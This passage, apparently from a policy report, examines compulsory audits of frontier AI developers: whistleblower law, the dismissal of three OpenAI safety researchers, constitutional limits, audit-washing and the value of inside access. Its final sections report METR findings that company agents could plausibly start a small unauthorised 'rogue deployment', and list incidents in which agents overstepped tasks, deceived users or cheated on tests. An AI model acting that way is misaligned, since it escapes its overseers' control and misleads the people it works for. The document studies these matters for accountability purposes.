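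Staff had also been complaining about OpenAI's security since before it launched ChatGPT in 2022, according to five people cited in The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Some employees took their concerns to the board and concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show that its security programme is working.

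Even so, dissent is one of the few pressures that can work within days. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that objecting staff, journalists and outside critics have achieved a remarkable amount with modest effort, partly because AI companies fear losing the people they need. He does not treat such pressure as a replacement for law, and he criticises Anthropic for circulating a draft federal bill that he says would stop states from requiring independent evaluations.

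Whistleblowing depends on legal protection because employees who speak up risk their jobs. SB 53 protects staff who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the statute, to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to deal with it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. If a dismissed employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

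SB 53 does not offer whistleblowers a reward, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10% to 30% of what it collects when the sanctions exceed $1 million. A 30% share of SB 53's maximum fine would be $300,000, which might not replace one year's pay for a senior AI researcher.

#### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. All three had spent months urging the company to keep its models' written reasoning readable, so that people could monitor what the models were doing.

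The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, published a story about a technique behind OpenAI's latest model, and OpenAI began looking for the leaker. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. On some of the phones, it found Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt that had disappearing messages turned on. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and METR had hired him to help analyse the Hugging Face logs. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three researchers in simultaneous meetings.

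The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduced. He believes the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor AI agents. Wang said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove the access nearly a year earlier, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

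OpenAI says that it dismissed the three for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, and that their safety concerns played no part. Its research leaders said that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" the three had published, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The company told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, in a report republished by KJZZ as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It told The Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that it had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself. It has not publicly specified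 the violations.

An outsider cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI has the results of its investigation and may have legal reasons not to publish them. A company must also be able to dismiss people who leak real secrets, even if they work on safety. But the effect on other staff does not depend on who is right. The researchers wrote that their former colleagues were now "afraid to speak" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). They asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups, so that nobody has to guess. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi points out that a company can declare its support for open dialogue, as OpenAI did, without giving anything up. Clear rules on working with outside groups would be better evidence of that support.

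The case exposes a gap in the Californian statute, which does not list talking to METR or to Greenblatt as a protected disclosure, even though invited review depends on staff talking freely to the reviewers. Korbak's warnings to his own managers might qualify if they concerned a sufficiently serious danger, but he would have to sue to find out, and his lawyers would need OpenAI's internal messages to test its explanation. An employee's tip can tell the attorney general where to look, but the attorney general would still need a way to get the company's files to confirm it.

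### The objections to a mandate

#### Standards are immature

If a legislature requires a particular test, companies may have to keep using it after it stops being informative. The model providers warned that the EU's draft code could restrict "emerging best practices", and objected to repeating evaluations every six months whether or not the model had changed. Tests can become outdated quickly. Monitoring a model's written reasoning was among the most useful safety techniques of 2025, but by the summer of 2026 some AI company workers were discussing models that could reason longer while writing down fewer steps. Such a model might pass a mandatory check of its written reasoning because it had written down so little.

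Writing the test into the law does create this danger, but a legislature can instead require an auditor to check whether the developer followed its own framework, and leave the methods to a regulator that can revise them. The securities laws of 1933 and 1934 required American companies to file audited accounts, before the accounting profession began issuing official bulletins on accounting principles in 1939. The mandate gave people a reason to agree on standards. Waiting may also make audits harder. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that more powerful models are more difficult to oversee.

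#### Auditors are few

METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and only two of its employees and a contractor worked on the Hugging Face report. Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability centre at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the field is "not robust enough right now". If every developer suddenly needed an audit, many would have to hire auditors with little experience of frontier models.

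A rough calculation suggests how large the shortage is. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo Research, one of four evaluators that signed agreements with OpenAI in November, will have a team of six inside the company for four months. That comes to two years of one person's work. If 15 developers each needed four such assessments a year, the total would be

15 × 4 × 2 = 120 full-time evaluators.

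That is more than twice METR's staff, but small compared with the thousands of people who work for the developers. METR has already raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, and Vals AI, a commercial evaluator, grew from eight employees to about 30 in a year. Experienced people will take longer to find than money, particularly as developers can pay them more. This is a good argument for delaying the start of a mandate, as in Illinois, but a weaker argument against ever having one, because firms have little reason to train auditors if nobody has to hire them.

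#### Outsiders create security risks

The model providers objected most firmly to giving evaluators "grey-box and white-box access", which lets them see some or all of a model's inner workings. They called this a "red line" because it could weaken security and expose intellectual property. They wanted to limit evaluators to an API, the interface customers' software uses to send requests to a model and receive answers, and they wanted evaluators to have no right to publish their results.

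Security incidents at METR show why they worry. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, which gave access to models that were already public. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*, the attackers used the key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 in credits, which the developer had supplied free. In early May, hackers also began a sustained campaign to reach METR's internal data, scanning its newly launched services and trying to trick staff into giving up their credentials.

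METR believes that the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case, and its consultant, the security firm Calif, confirmed its findings on the stolen key (METR, 2026). METR still considered both incidents "near-misses". It has since hired a security lead and separated its public applications from its internal systems, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*. Its staff can see records only from models they have permission to study, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). But METR, a small organisation, took three weeks to stop the use of a stolen key. If it held access to unreleased models from several developers, a spy could get more from breaking into METR than from attacking any one developer.

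Developers have similar problems with their own staff. In October federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Former employees say that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects. Adding six screened outsiders to a company of thousands increases the risk, but probably not by much if they work on the company's own computers and take no copies away. Limiting them to an API would reduce the risk further, but it would also prevent them from checking most of the commitments in the frameworks, including those on who can reach the weights and whether the company ran all its tests.

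Trade secrets need similar precautions. Anthropic's agreement with METR gives the evaluators access close to an employee's but excludes model architectures, which Anthropic considers especially likely to leak. American law also protects companies that have to give secrets to the government. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about data a pesticide maker had submitted to regulators, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property and that the government may have to pay compensation if it discloses them after promising confidentiality. A law can therefore give an inspector access to secrets without making them public.

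#### Compliance costs favour large companies

An audit costs a small company proportionally more. If an audit costs €2 million, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion would spend 0.01% of it on the audit, while a start-up with a turnover of €50 million would spend 4%. A rule meant to restrain the largest developers could therefore protect them from smaller competitors.

Legislators can largely avoid this by requiring audits only of the largest companies, as the FRONTIER Act would. For those companies, the price of an audit matters less than the time it takes from the people who understand the models. The model providers argued that checking whether a company follows its framework would "divert critical resources from actual risk mitigation efforts". That is plausible, since somebody like Korbak has to explain the systems to the auditors. Auditors should therefore check the most important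 commitments first and avoid asking for the same documents twice.

### What the US Constitution allows

Voluntary review has a legal advantage in the United States. The Constitution restrains the government, so a law that compels a developer to admit an inspector may raise several constitutional questions that don't arise when the developer invites METR to review it.

#### Inspections without a warrant

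The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a workplace safety inspector needs a warrant if the owner refuses entry. Such a warrant is easier to get than one in a criminal case. The inspector does not need evidence that the business broke the law, because a judge can approve the visit if a neutral plan selected the business for inspection. Routine audits by a regulator could work the same way.

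Officials can inspect some businesses without a warrant because their industries have been closely regulated for so long that owners cannot expect much privacy. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court applied this exception to a vehicle junkyard, on condition that the statute limited when, where and what officials could search. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it refused to add hotels, saying it had recognised only four such industries: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. Frontier AI may not qualify because it has had so little regulation, so Congress would be wise to provide for warrants except in emergencies.

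A regulator can subpoena documents without a warrant. The request must be relevant and reasonably specific, and *Patel* confirmed that a business must normally have the chance to object before a neutral decision-maker, without first being punished for refusing. A developer with good lawyers can use that chance to delay, but it usually cannot withhold relevant records indefinitely.

#### Compelled disclosure and free speech

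The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can generally require a business to state plain, uncontroversial facts about what it sells, if the requirement serves a legitimate purpose and is not unduly burdensome. A duty to publish the number of security incidents would probably meet this test, but a duty to publish the company's opinion on whether its model could cause a catastrophe is more open to legal challenge.

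Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court for California show that courts can block mandatory reporting. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that online businesses assess the risk of exposing children to harmful material and give the state their reports on request, even though the reports went to officials and not to the public. Both cases concerned opinions about lawful speech, however, and a report on whether a model can break into computer networks looks more like ordinary product safety.

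This limit complicates the case for compulsory disclosure as a milder alternative to inspection. A mandatory risk report forces the company to say something, whereas an inspector can read existing test logs without requiring it to speak. Inspection may therefore raise fewer free-speech problems than disclosure, though it raises more privacy problems.

#### The privilege against self-incrimination

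The Fifth Amendment says that nobody can be forced to be a witness against himself in a criminal case. The Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that companies cannot use this protection, and in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) that a person who keeps a company's records must produce them even if they incriminate him personally. But prosecutors may not tell the jury that he was the one who handed them over.

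An individual engineer can still refuse to answer questions if the answers could help convict her of a crime, but not merely because they would embarrass her employer or expose it to a fine. The government can force her to testify by granting immunity, which stops prosecutors from using her testimony, or anything they learn from it, against her. After a serious incident, investigators might lose some interviews because of this privilege, but the developer could not use it to withhold its logs, test results or internal messages.

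## The case that audits can replace the protection they are meant to secure

Some people who distrust compulsory audits want stricter rules for AI developers. They fear that legislators who require an audit will think they have dealt with the danger and do nothing more. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University who has mostly studied privacy, put this view to a US Senate subcommittee in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (Hartzog, 2023). He says companies have used audits, assessments and certifications to reduce privacy law to "a managerial box-checking exercise". A company's duty not to harm people then becomes a duty to keep its paperwork in order. Hartzog considers audits necessary but objects to relying on them alone, because they reassure the public whether or not anyone is safer.

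In 2023 a US government agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, asked whether accountability practices such as audits could achieve much without legal standards and enforceable limits on risk. Hartzog, Richards and colleagues argue in *Against AI Half Measures* that they could not. The White House accord illustrates their concern. It sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, so a company could pass its audit and then release a model that helps people make biological weapons.

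### How a procedure comes to count as compliance

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination but leaves employers to work out how to comply. Many wrote anti-discrimination policies, set up grievance procedures and trained their managers. Judges then began to treat these measures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, sometimes without asking whether they worked. In *Barrett v. Applied Radiant Energy* (2001), a federal appeals court held that handing out an anti-harassment policy was "compelling proof" that a company had taken reasonable care. Edelman called the measures "symbolic structures" and the process "legal endogeneity", because companies were helping to decide what the law required of them.

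In 2011 Edelman and colleagues published an analysis of more than a thousand federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges had become more deferential to employers' internal compliance measures over time. Judges deferred most when the person suing had little power and when they had to rule on something inside the company that was hard to observe. Both conditions would often hold in a case about whether an AI developer had tested a model properly.

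The study doesn't show that the measures were useless. In 2006, three other sociologists, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, compared 708 American workplaces over three decades and found that diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management, whereas making a particular person or committee responsible for progress did more. A judge who looked only at whether a company had a procedure would not have known which procedures changed results.

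In *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman (2020) found the same process in privacy law. He interviewed engineers, privacy staff and executives at firms that sell compliance software, and concluded that people were mistaking "toothless trainings, audits, and paper trails" for compliance. His interviews are good evidence of how this happens but weaker evidence of how often it does.

Facebook's 2012 settlement with the FTC shows how an outside audit can replace the protection it is meant to secure. The order required a "comprehensive privacy program" that was "reasonably designed" to protect users, and an independent assessment every two years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, which concluded that in the two years to February 2017 the company's controls had worked well enough to give reasonable assurance that users' privacy was protected. During those two years, Facebook learned that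 an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The FTC took no public action until newspapers revealed in March 2018 how many people's data the consultancy had obtained.

The FTC's investigation ended in a $5 billion penalty in 2019. The agency's new order kept the assessments but required the assessor to gather and test evidence independently instead of relying mainly on what management said. The FTC also gained the power to approve or remove the assessor. The case therefore counts heavily against weak audits of a vague duty, but much less against audits in general.

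European regulators could make a similar mistake with AI. The AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks is about as vague as "reasonably designed". If officials checked only whether a company had written the documents specified in the code of practice, producing those documents would in practice become the duty. The Commission can help guard against this by using its power to test models itself.

### Audit-washing

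Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu, in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), use the term "audit-washing" for inadequate audits that make a company look compliant and hide bad practice. In January 2021, HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, announced that an outside audit had found its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the report and objected that the auditor had examined one narrow use of the software, not the analysis of applicants' faces that critics had complained about. The announcement could therefore mislead even if everything in the auditor's report was true.

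Goodman and Trehu argue that an audit means little unless people know who carries it out, what it covers, what it is for, and how and by what standard the auditor reaches a judgement. People also need to know what happens if the company fails the audit. Three American schemes differ a good deal on these points.

| | New York City's law on hiring software | White House accord | Illinois's SB 315 |
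|---|---|---|---|
| Who audits | An independent auditor, whom the employer or software seller usually pays | An external auditor or evaluator that the developer hires; no required qualifications | A third party that the developer hires, which must disclose conflicts of interest |
| What the audit covers | How often the software favours applicants of each sex and racial or ethnic group | Whether internal controls work | Whether the developer has substantially complied with the statute, and its internal controls |
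| Against which standard | A formula that the city sets, with no pass mark | None in the accord itself | "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" |
| What follows | The employer publishes a summary and may keep using the software, though discrimination law still applies | A board committee receives the report; no legal penalty | The attorney general can read the report, and the developer publishes a summary |

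The accord leaves all four questions more or less open, so it offers the most room for audit-washing. Illinois does much better, but it requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, which may hardly exist yet. When California was considering a register of AI auditors, business groups objected that the auditing field was "virtually non-existent" and had no comprehensive standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for legislators, quotes their letter. If the groups are right, auditors and developers will probably write most of the standards before the first audits in 2028. Edelman thought employers gained their influence over discrimination law in the same way.

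Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, think current approaches to auditing "can be actively harmful". They think internal audits make "safety-washing" easy, and that external audits are better only if they follow credible standards. They do not expect industry to produce such standards. An independent board could reduce the problem, but its members would need technical knowledge that is found mostly in AI companies.

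### When passing an audit protects the company

A safe harbour is a rule that shields a company from some legal consequences if it meets a stated condition. When that condition is passing an audit, the audit can decide the case instead of being only evidence of whether the company was careful.

Under the first version of California's SB 813, the bill to let private bodies certify AI models, certification would have been a complete defence if a certified model injured someone or damaged property, unless the misconduct was intentional. The defence would have covered businesses that used the model as well as its developer, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a largely critical analysis.

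California had not managed to make audits compulsory, and supporters reasonably argued that developers would be more willing to let outsiders in if they got something valuable in return. To become a certifier, an organisation had to explain how it would audit models, obtain incident reports from developers and enforce protections for whistleblowers. The scheme might therefore have revealed evidence that nobody could otherwise demand before an accident. A group of academics and civil society experts also argued that independent specialists could keep standards up to date more easily than a government agency. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself.

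A liability shield strong enough to attract companies also removes some of their reason to be careful. Suppose a developer expects to pay $20 million in damages over the life of a model. An extra safeguard that the certifier does not require would cost $5 million and reduce the expected damages to $8 million.

| Effect of a certificate in court | Expected damages without the safeguard | Expected damages with it | Is the safeguard worth $5 million? | What the certificate saves a developer that has the safeguard |
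|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $8 million | Yes, by $7 million | Nothing |
| Defeats half of all claims | $10 million | $4 million | Yes, by $1 million | $4 million |
| Defeats every claim | $0 | $0 | No | $8 million |

If certification is a complete defence, the developer gains the most from being certified and nothing from adding a safeguard the certifier doesn't require. The certifier could solve this by requiring the safeguard, but only if it has thought of it. Requiring it might also drive the developer to a less strict certifier. The Senate Judiciary Committee expected certifiers to compete for business by lowering their standards.

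The committee gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. Businesses would have a reason to avoid looking for dangers, because knowing about them might make the misconduct look intentional. A complete defence would also end many lawsuits before discovery, so the public would lose one of the few ways to find out whether the certifier had done its job.

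Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers who sue on behalf of injured people, thought the safe harbour unnecessary because a company can already tell a court that it followed a good standard, and the court can take that into account. This seems right as a point about fairness to defendants, but it doesn't address the supporters' argument that companies may need a stronger incentive to volunteer.

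In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. A court would have assumed that the developer of a certified model had taken due care until the claimant produced evidence otherwise, and most of that evidence would have been in the developer's files. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators later removed the presumption too.

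The law Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains no safe harbour. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the occurrence of an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. A developer can cite an audit to show it was careful, but the court can still decide it was careless. A claimant might also use an audit against the developer, for example if the auditor warned of the danger and the developer did nothing.

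That avoids the harm critics feared, but it leaves developers with little legal incentive to hire an auditor, and the law does not require them to. BSA, a software trade association, welcomed late amendments that made this clear. It also recommended impact assessments and risk management programmes as ways to avoid the problems of third-party audits. Companies usually run these themselves, which makes these alternatives closer to the internal procedures that Waldman found substituting for privacy protection.

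### Could substantive limits work without inspection?

Hartzog would start with bans, and asked Congress to prohibit practices including social scoring, predictive policing, emotion recognition, and fully automated hiring and firing. He also proposed duties of loyalty and care towards people who are vulnerable to a company's AI systems, strong liability rules, and licences that companies would have to earn before entering the market. These rules would give audits limits to measure companies against, without which an audit means little. Whether anyone could enforce the rules without looking inside a company depends on the rule.

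A ban on a visible product is the easiest to check. If a state banned companion chatbots for children, an official could try to open an account as a 12-year-old. Bans on how an organisation uses a product are harder to check. San Francisco and Austin had clear rules restricting their police forces' use of facial recognition, but the public needed reporters at The Washington Post to reveal in 2024 that officers in both cities had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

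For frontier AI, the most important bans would be harder still. If a legislature turned the Seoul promise into law and banned any model that gave too much help with biological weapons, somebody would have to measure how much help each model gave, including models that the developer used only internally. A ban on training runs above a certain amount of computing power would be easier to define, but regulators would need to know how much each company had used. The EU currently relies largely on what companies declare.

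A duty of loyalty raises similar problems. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to keep lonely users talking for as long as possible, even when this makes them unhappier. Users might notice that they talk to it a lot, but to prove disloyalty, a regulator would want to know what the company rewarded the model for during training and what the company's own studies found about users' wellbeing. Strict liability would remove the need to prove motive, but not the need to prove harm or causation.

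Alongside his rules, Hartzog asked Congress to protect whistleblowers and outside researchers and to give the FTC more staff, and he said that substantive duties would strengthen audits and certifications. His disagreement with supporters of audits is therefore partly about what to legislate first. If a legislature has time for only one bill, requiring audits without setting limits on companies' conduct may produce years of favourable reports on companies that have promised very little. A bill that set those limits instead would at least give courts, employees and journalists a rule to apply when evidence came out.

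Licensing comes closest to doing both jobs. In a June 2026 essay that the Assembly committee quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to airplanes. He proposed that qualified third parties test them for four dangers and that the government be able to block or reverse the release of any that failed. If a developer released a model without permission, the violation would be publicly visible. A regulator would also need less power to compel evidence, because it could refuse a licence until the company supplied enough.

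The regulator would still have to check that the evidence was true. Drug makers need the Food and Drug Administration's approval to sell a medicine in the United States, but in 2013 the US subsidiary of Ranbaxy, an Indian manufacturer, pleaded guilty to charges that included making false statements to the agency. A former employee had reported the company for falsifying data. A regulator that can only block a model's release also has no power over a model that the developer keeps for its own use.

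## Can outsiders detect a broken commitment without inside access?

Outsiders can usually tell whether an AI developer has published what it promised to publish, and sometimes whether a released model behaves as promised. They rarely find out on their own whether the company skipped a test, gave too many employees access to its model weights, or used a dangerous model internally. Nobody knows how many such breaches go unnoticed, but there is some evidence about what outsiders catch and what they learn when a company gives them inside access.

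### What public documents show

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 30 yes-or-no indicators to score 16 companies on the eight promises they had made to the Biden administration. The promise to protect model weights, for instance, had three indicators: whether the company secures the weights against hackers, has a programme to detect threats from its own staff, and gives access only to employees who need it. A company earned a point if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

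The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government.

A low score does not prove a breach, because only one of the eight promises required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security that keeps the details from attackers would score zero, the same as a company with no security. Scores can also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for labelling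 AI-generated audio and images. The scores measure what companies disclose better than they measure whether companies keep their promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report on what they did to meet a commitment, perhaps six months after making it.

A missing document matters more when a company promised to publish it. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the 16 signatories of the Seoul commitments after their February 2025 deadline and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F.

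The Midas Project has also used public documents to accuse OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53. It was able to complain about the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex within days of the model's release because OpenAI had published the model's "High" cybersecurity rating. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI relied on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts to conclude that the model could not work autonomously for long periods. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove this, since an earlier, less capable model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. An auditor could have checked the indirect tests but could not have settled the dispute over what the commitment meant. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

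A second complaint followed in September. In May 2026 OpenAI had published a new framework to comply with SB 53 and said it would assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) says that none of the reports on OpenAI's next three major releases mentioned a tier. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says does not assess loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and that the new framework explains how its existing practices fit the regulations. Anyone can see that the tiers are missing from the reports, but only OpenAI knows whether it assigned them without publishing them or never made the assessments.

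Google faced a similar complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it released as an experimental model in March 2025. It published a short safety document about three weeks later and a fuller report after that. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about testing. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. Google faced no penalty because the Seoul commitments don't include any. Outsiders could tell from the dates that the documents were late, but not what Google had tested before the release.

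In all these cases, a document was missing, late or inconsistent with another. A company that promptly published a complete report on tests it had never run would probably attract no complaint.

Outsiders also depend on companies for news of incidents. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that OpenAI reviewed its own models' activity and found that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. California had learned little from its subpoenas when it sued OpenAI in November, and the attorney general's office said that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

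### What each kind of access adds

Casper and colleagues made the main technical argument for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With black-box access, a tester can only send a model requests and read its answers, while white-box access also lets the tester look inside the model and retrain it. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers the company's documents, data and records of its own tests.

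Requests alone can prove that a safeguard fails, since one harmful answer is enough, but they are poor evidence that it works. Suppose a tester sends a model 1,000 randomly chosen requests and it gives no harmful answers. If its true failure rate were 0.3%, the chance of such a clean result would be

(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The tester can be fairly confident only that the rate of harmful answers is below 0.3%, which could still mean almost 30,000 harmful answers in 10 million similar requests. Attackers also do not choose their requests at random. A tester with white-box access can search for failures much more efficiently by calculating which changes to a request are most likely to break a safeguard.

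The table gives an example of a commitment that each kind of access allows someone to check.

| Access | Commitment that an outsider could then check | Why less access is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to the public model | The released model refuses to help make biological weapons | The company's documents describe the refusals but do not demonstrate them |
| Requests with safeguards off | The model is below the company's threshold for help with biological weapons | A refusal gives no sign of what the model could do |
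| Raw reasoning records | The model's written reasoning stays readable enough for staff to monitor it | Users often see only a summary of the reasoning |
| Weights | The company removed dangerous knowledge from the model, and did not merely train the model to withhold it | The tester may need to retrain the model or examine its internal workings |
| Training data | The company kept the questions from its safety tests out of the training data | The weights contain no readable list of what the model learned from |
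| Staff and internal documents | The company ran every promised test before release and limited who could reach the weights | The model and its data do not record what employees did |

One kind of access doesn't necessarily include another. An auditor may have a model's weights but not the company's emails, or the emails but no way to test the model. Most of the promises in the White House accord concern internal controls, so an auditor could check them with documents and interviews, possibly without the weights. Checking Seoul's promise to withhold dangerous models requires both kinds of access, because the auditor has to measure what the model can do and find out how the company used it.

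Interviews can reveal mistakes that a company has not noticed. When METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, its follow-up questions helped Anthropic discover internal miscommunications about training methods that might make its models' reasoning harder to monitor. Testing the public model would not have uncovered these miscommunications.

### How much an auditor has to take on trust

Even an auditor with broad access relies on the company to hand over the right files. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe how confident people can be in an audit's conclusions:

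- Level 1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly draws conclusions about a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a minimum for frontier AI.
- Level 2 gives the auditor more non-public information, depends less on the company's own statements, and looks at risks across the whole company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
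- Level 3 requires the auditor to take still less for granted and to cover the full range of relevant systems, internal processes and risks.
- Level 4 allows the auditor to rule out the possibility that the company has deceived it about anything important.

Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so for now a law could require audits only at Level 1 or 2. Those audits would probably catch forgotten tests, careless security and confused record-keeping. They would be less reliable against a company that kept a second set of logs and lied about it. Brundage and colleagues want companies and governments to fund research on the higher levels, but until that research succeeds, lawmakers will have to deter deliberate deception in other ways, such as penalties for false statements and protection for whistleblowers.

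Under the proposal, auditors would look beyond released models to training, the use of computing power, records of management decisions and models that the company uses internally, because a model can cause harm without being released. To protect secrets, a company could show its most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team on its own premises. An audit's findings would lapse when an assumption behind them stopped being true. For example, if a company replaced a model's safeguards in March, it could no longer rely on a February audit of the old ones.

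Several of the paper's more than 40 authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they may gain from greater demand for audits. But they also admit that nobody can yet carry out the two most reliable kinds of audit, which does little to serve that interest.

### What four companies let METR see

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, provides the best evidence of what inside access adds. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part voluntarily. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about what these models could do, how employees used them, how the company monitored them and how fast AI was progressing.

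METR examined whether the companies' own AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. It expected them to become better at this within months. Outsiders could have guessed at the agents' abilities from public models, but would have had little basis for judging whether each company's monitoring would have stopped the agents.

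METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents acted clearly against a user's intentions.

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's published reports on its models | 21 |
| A blog post by OpenAI | 3 |
| METR's own tests of models the companies shared | 18 |
| Companies that shared incidents anonymously | 2 |

Of the 44 incidents, 24 (55%) were already public, but only because two companies had chosen to describe them, and 21 of those came from Anthropic. A company that published nothing would have added no incidents to the list, however badly its agents behaved, so the 55% figure is weaker support than it seems for the view that public information is enough.

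Outsiders also would not necessarily have missed the other 45% of incidents. METR chose its 18 test cases as the most interesting of more than 100 solutions in which models had cheated, and including them all would have made the public share much smaller. The incidents also may not have breached any commitment. Still, testing the models seems to have been more productive than asking the companies for incidents, which yielded only two.

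METR reports that 25 of the incidents involved both overstepping the task and some form of deception. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if the company had applied it. The records auditors need would therefore probably exist. But METR cannot rule out much worse incidents that the companies failed to notice or did not report. The companies could also ask METR to remove information and could withdraw without public notice, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then left.

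### Access for independent researchers

Most researchers have no agreement with a developer and can test only what it sells. The developer's terms of use may forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, and it can close the account of anyone who tries. Researchers also worry that a developer could sue them under American anti-hacking laws.

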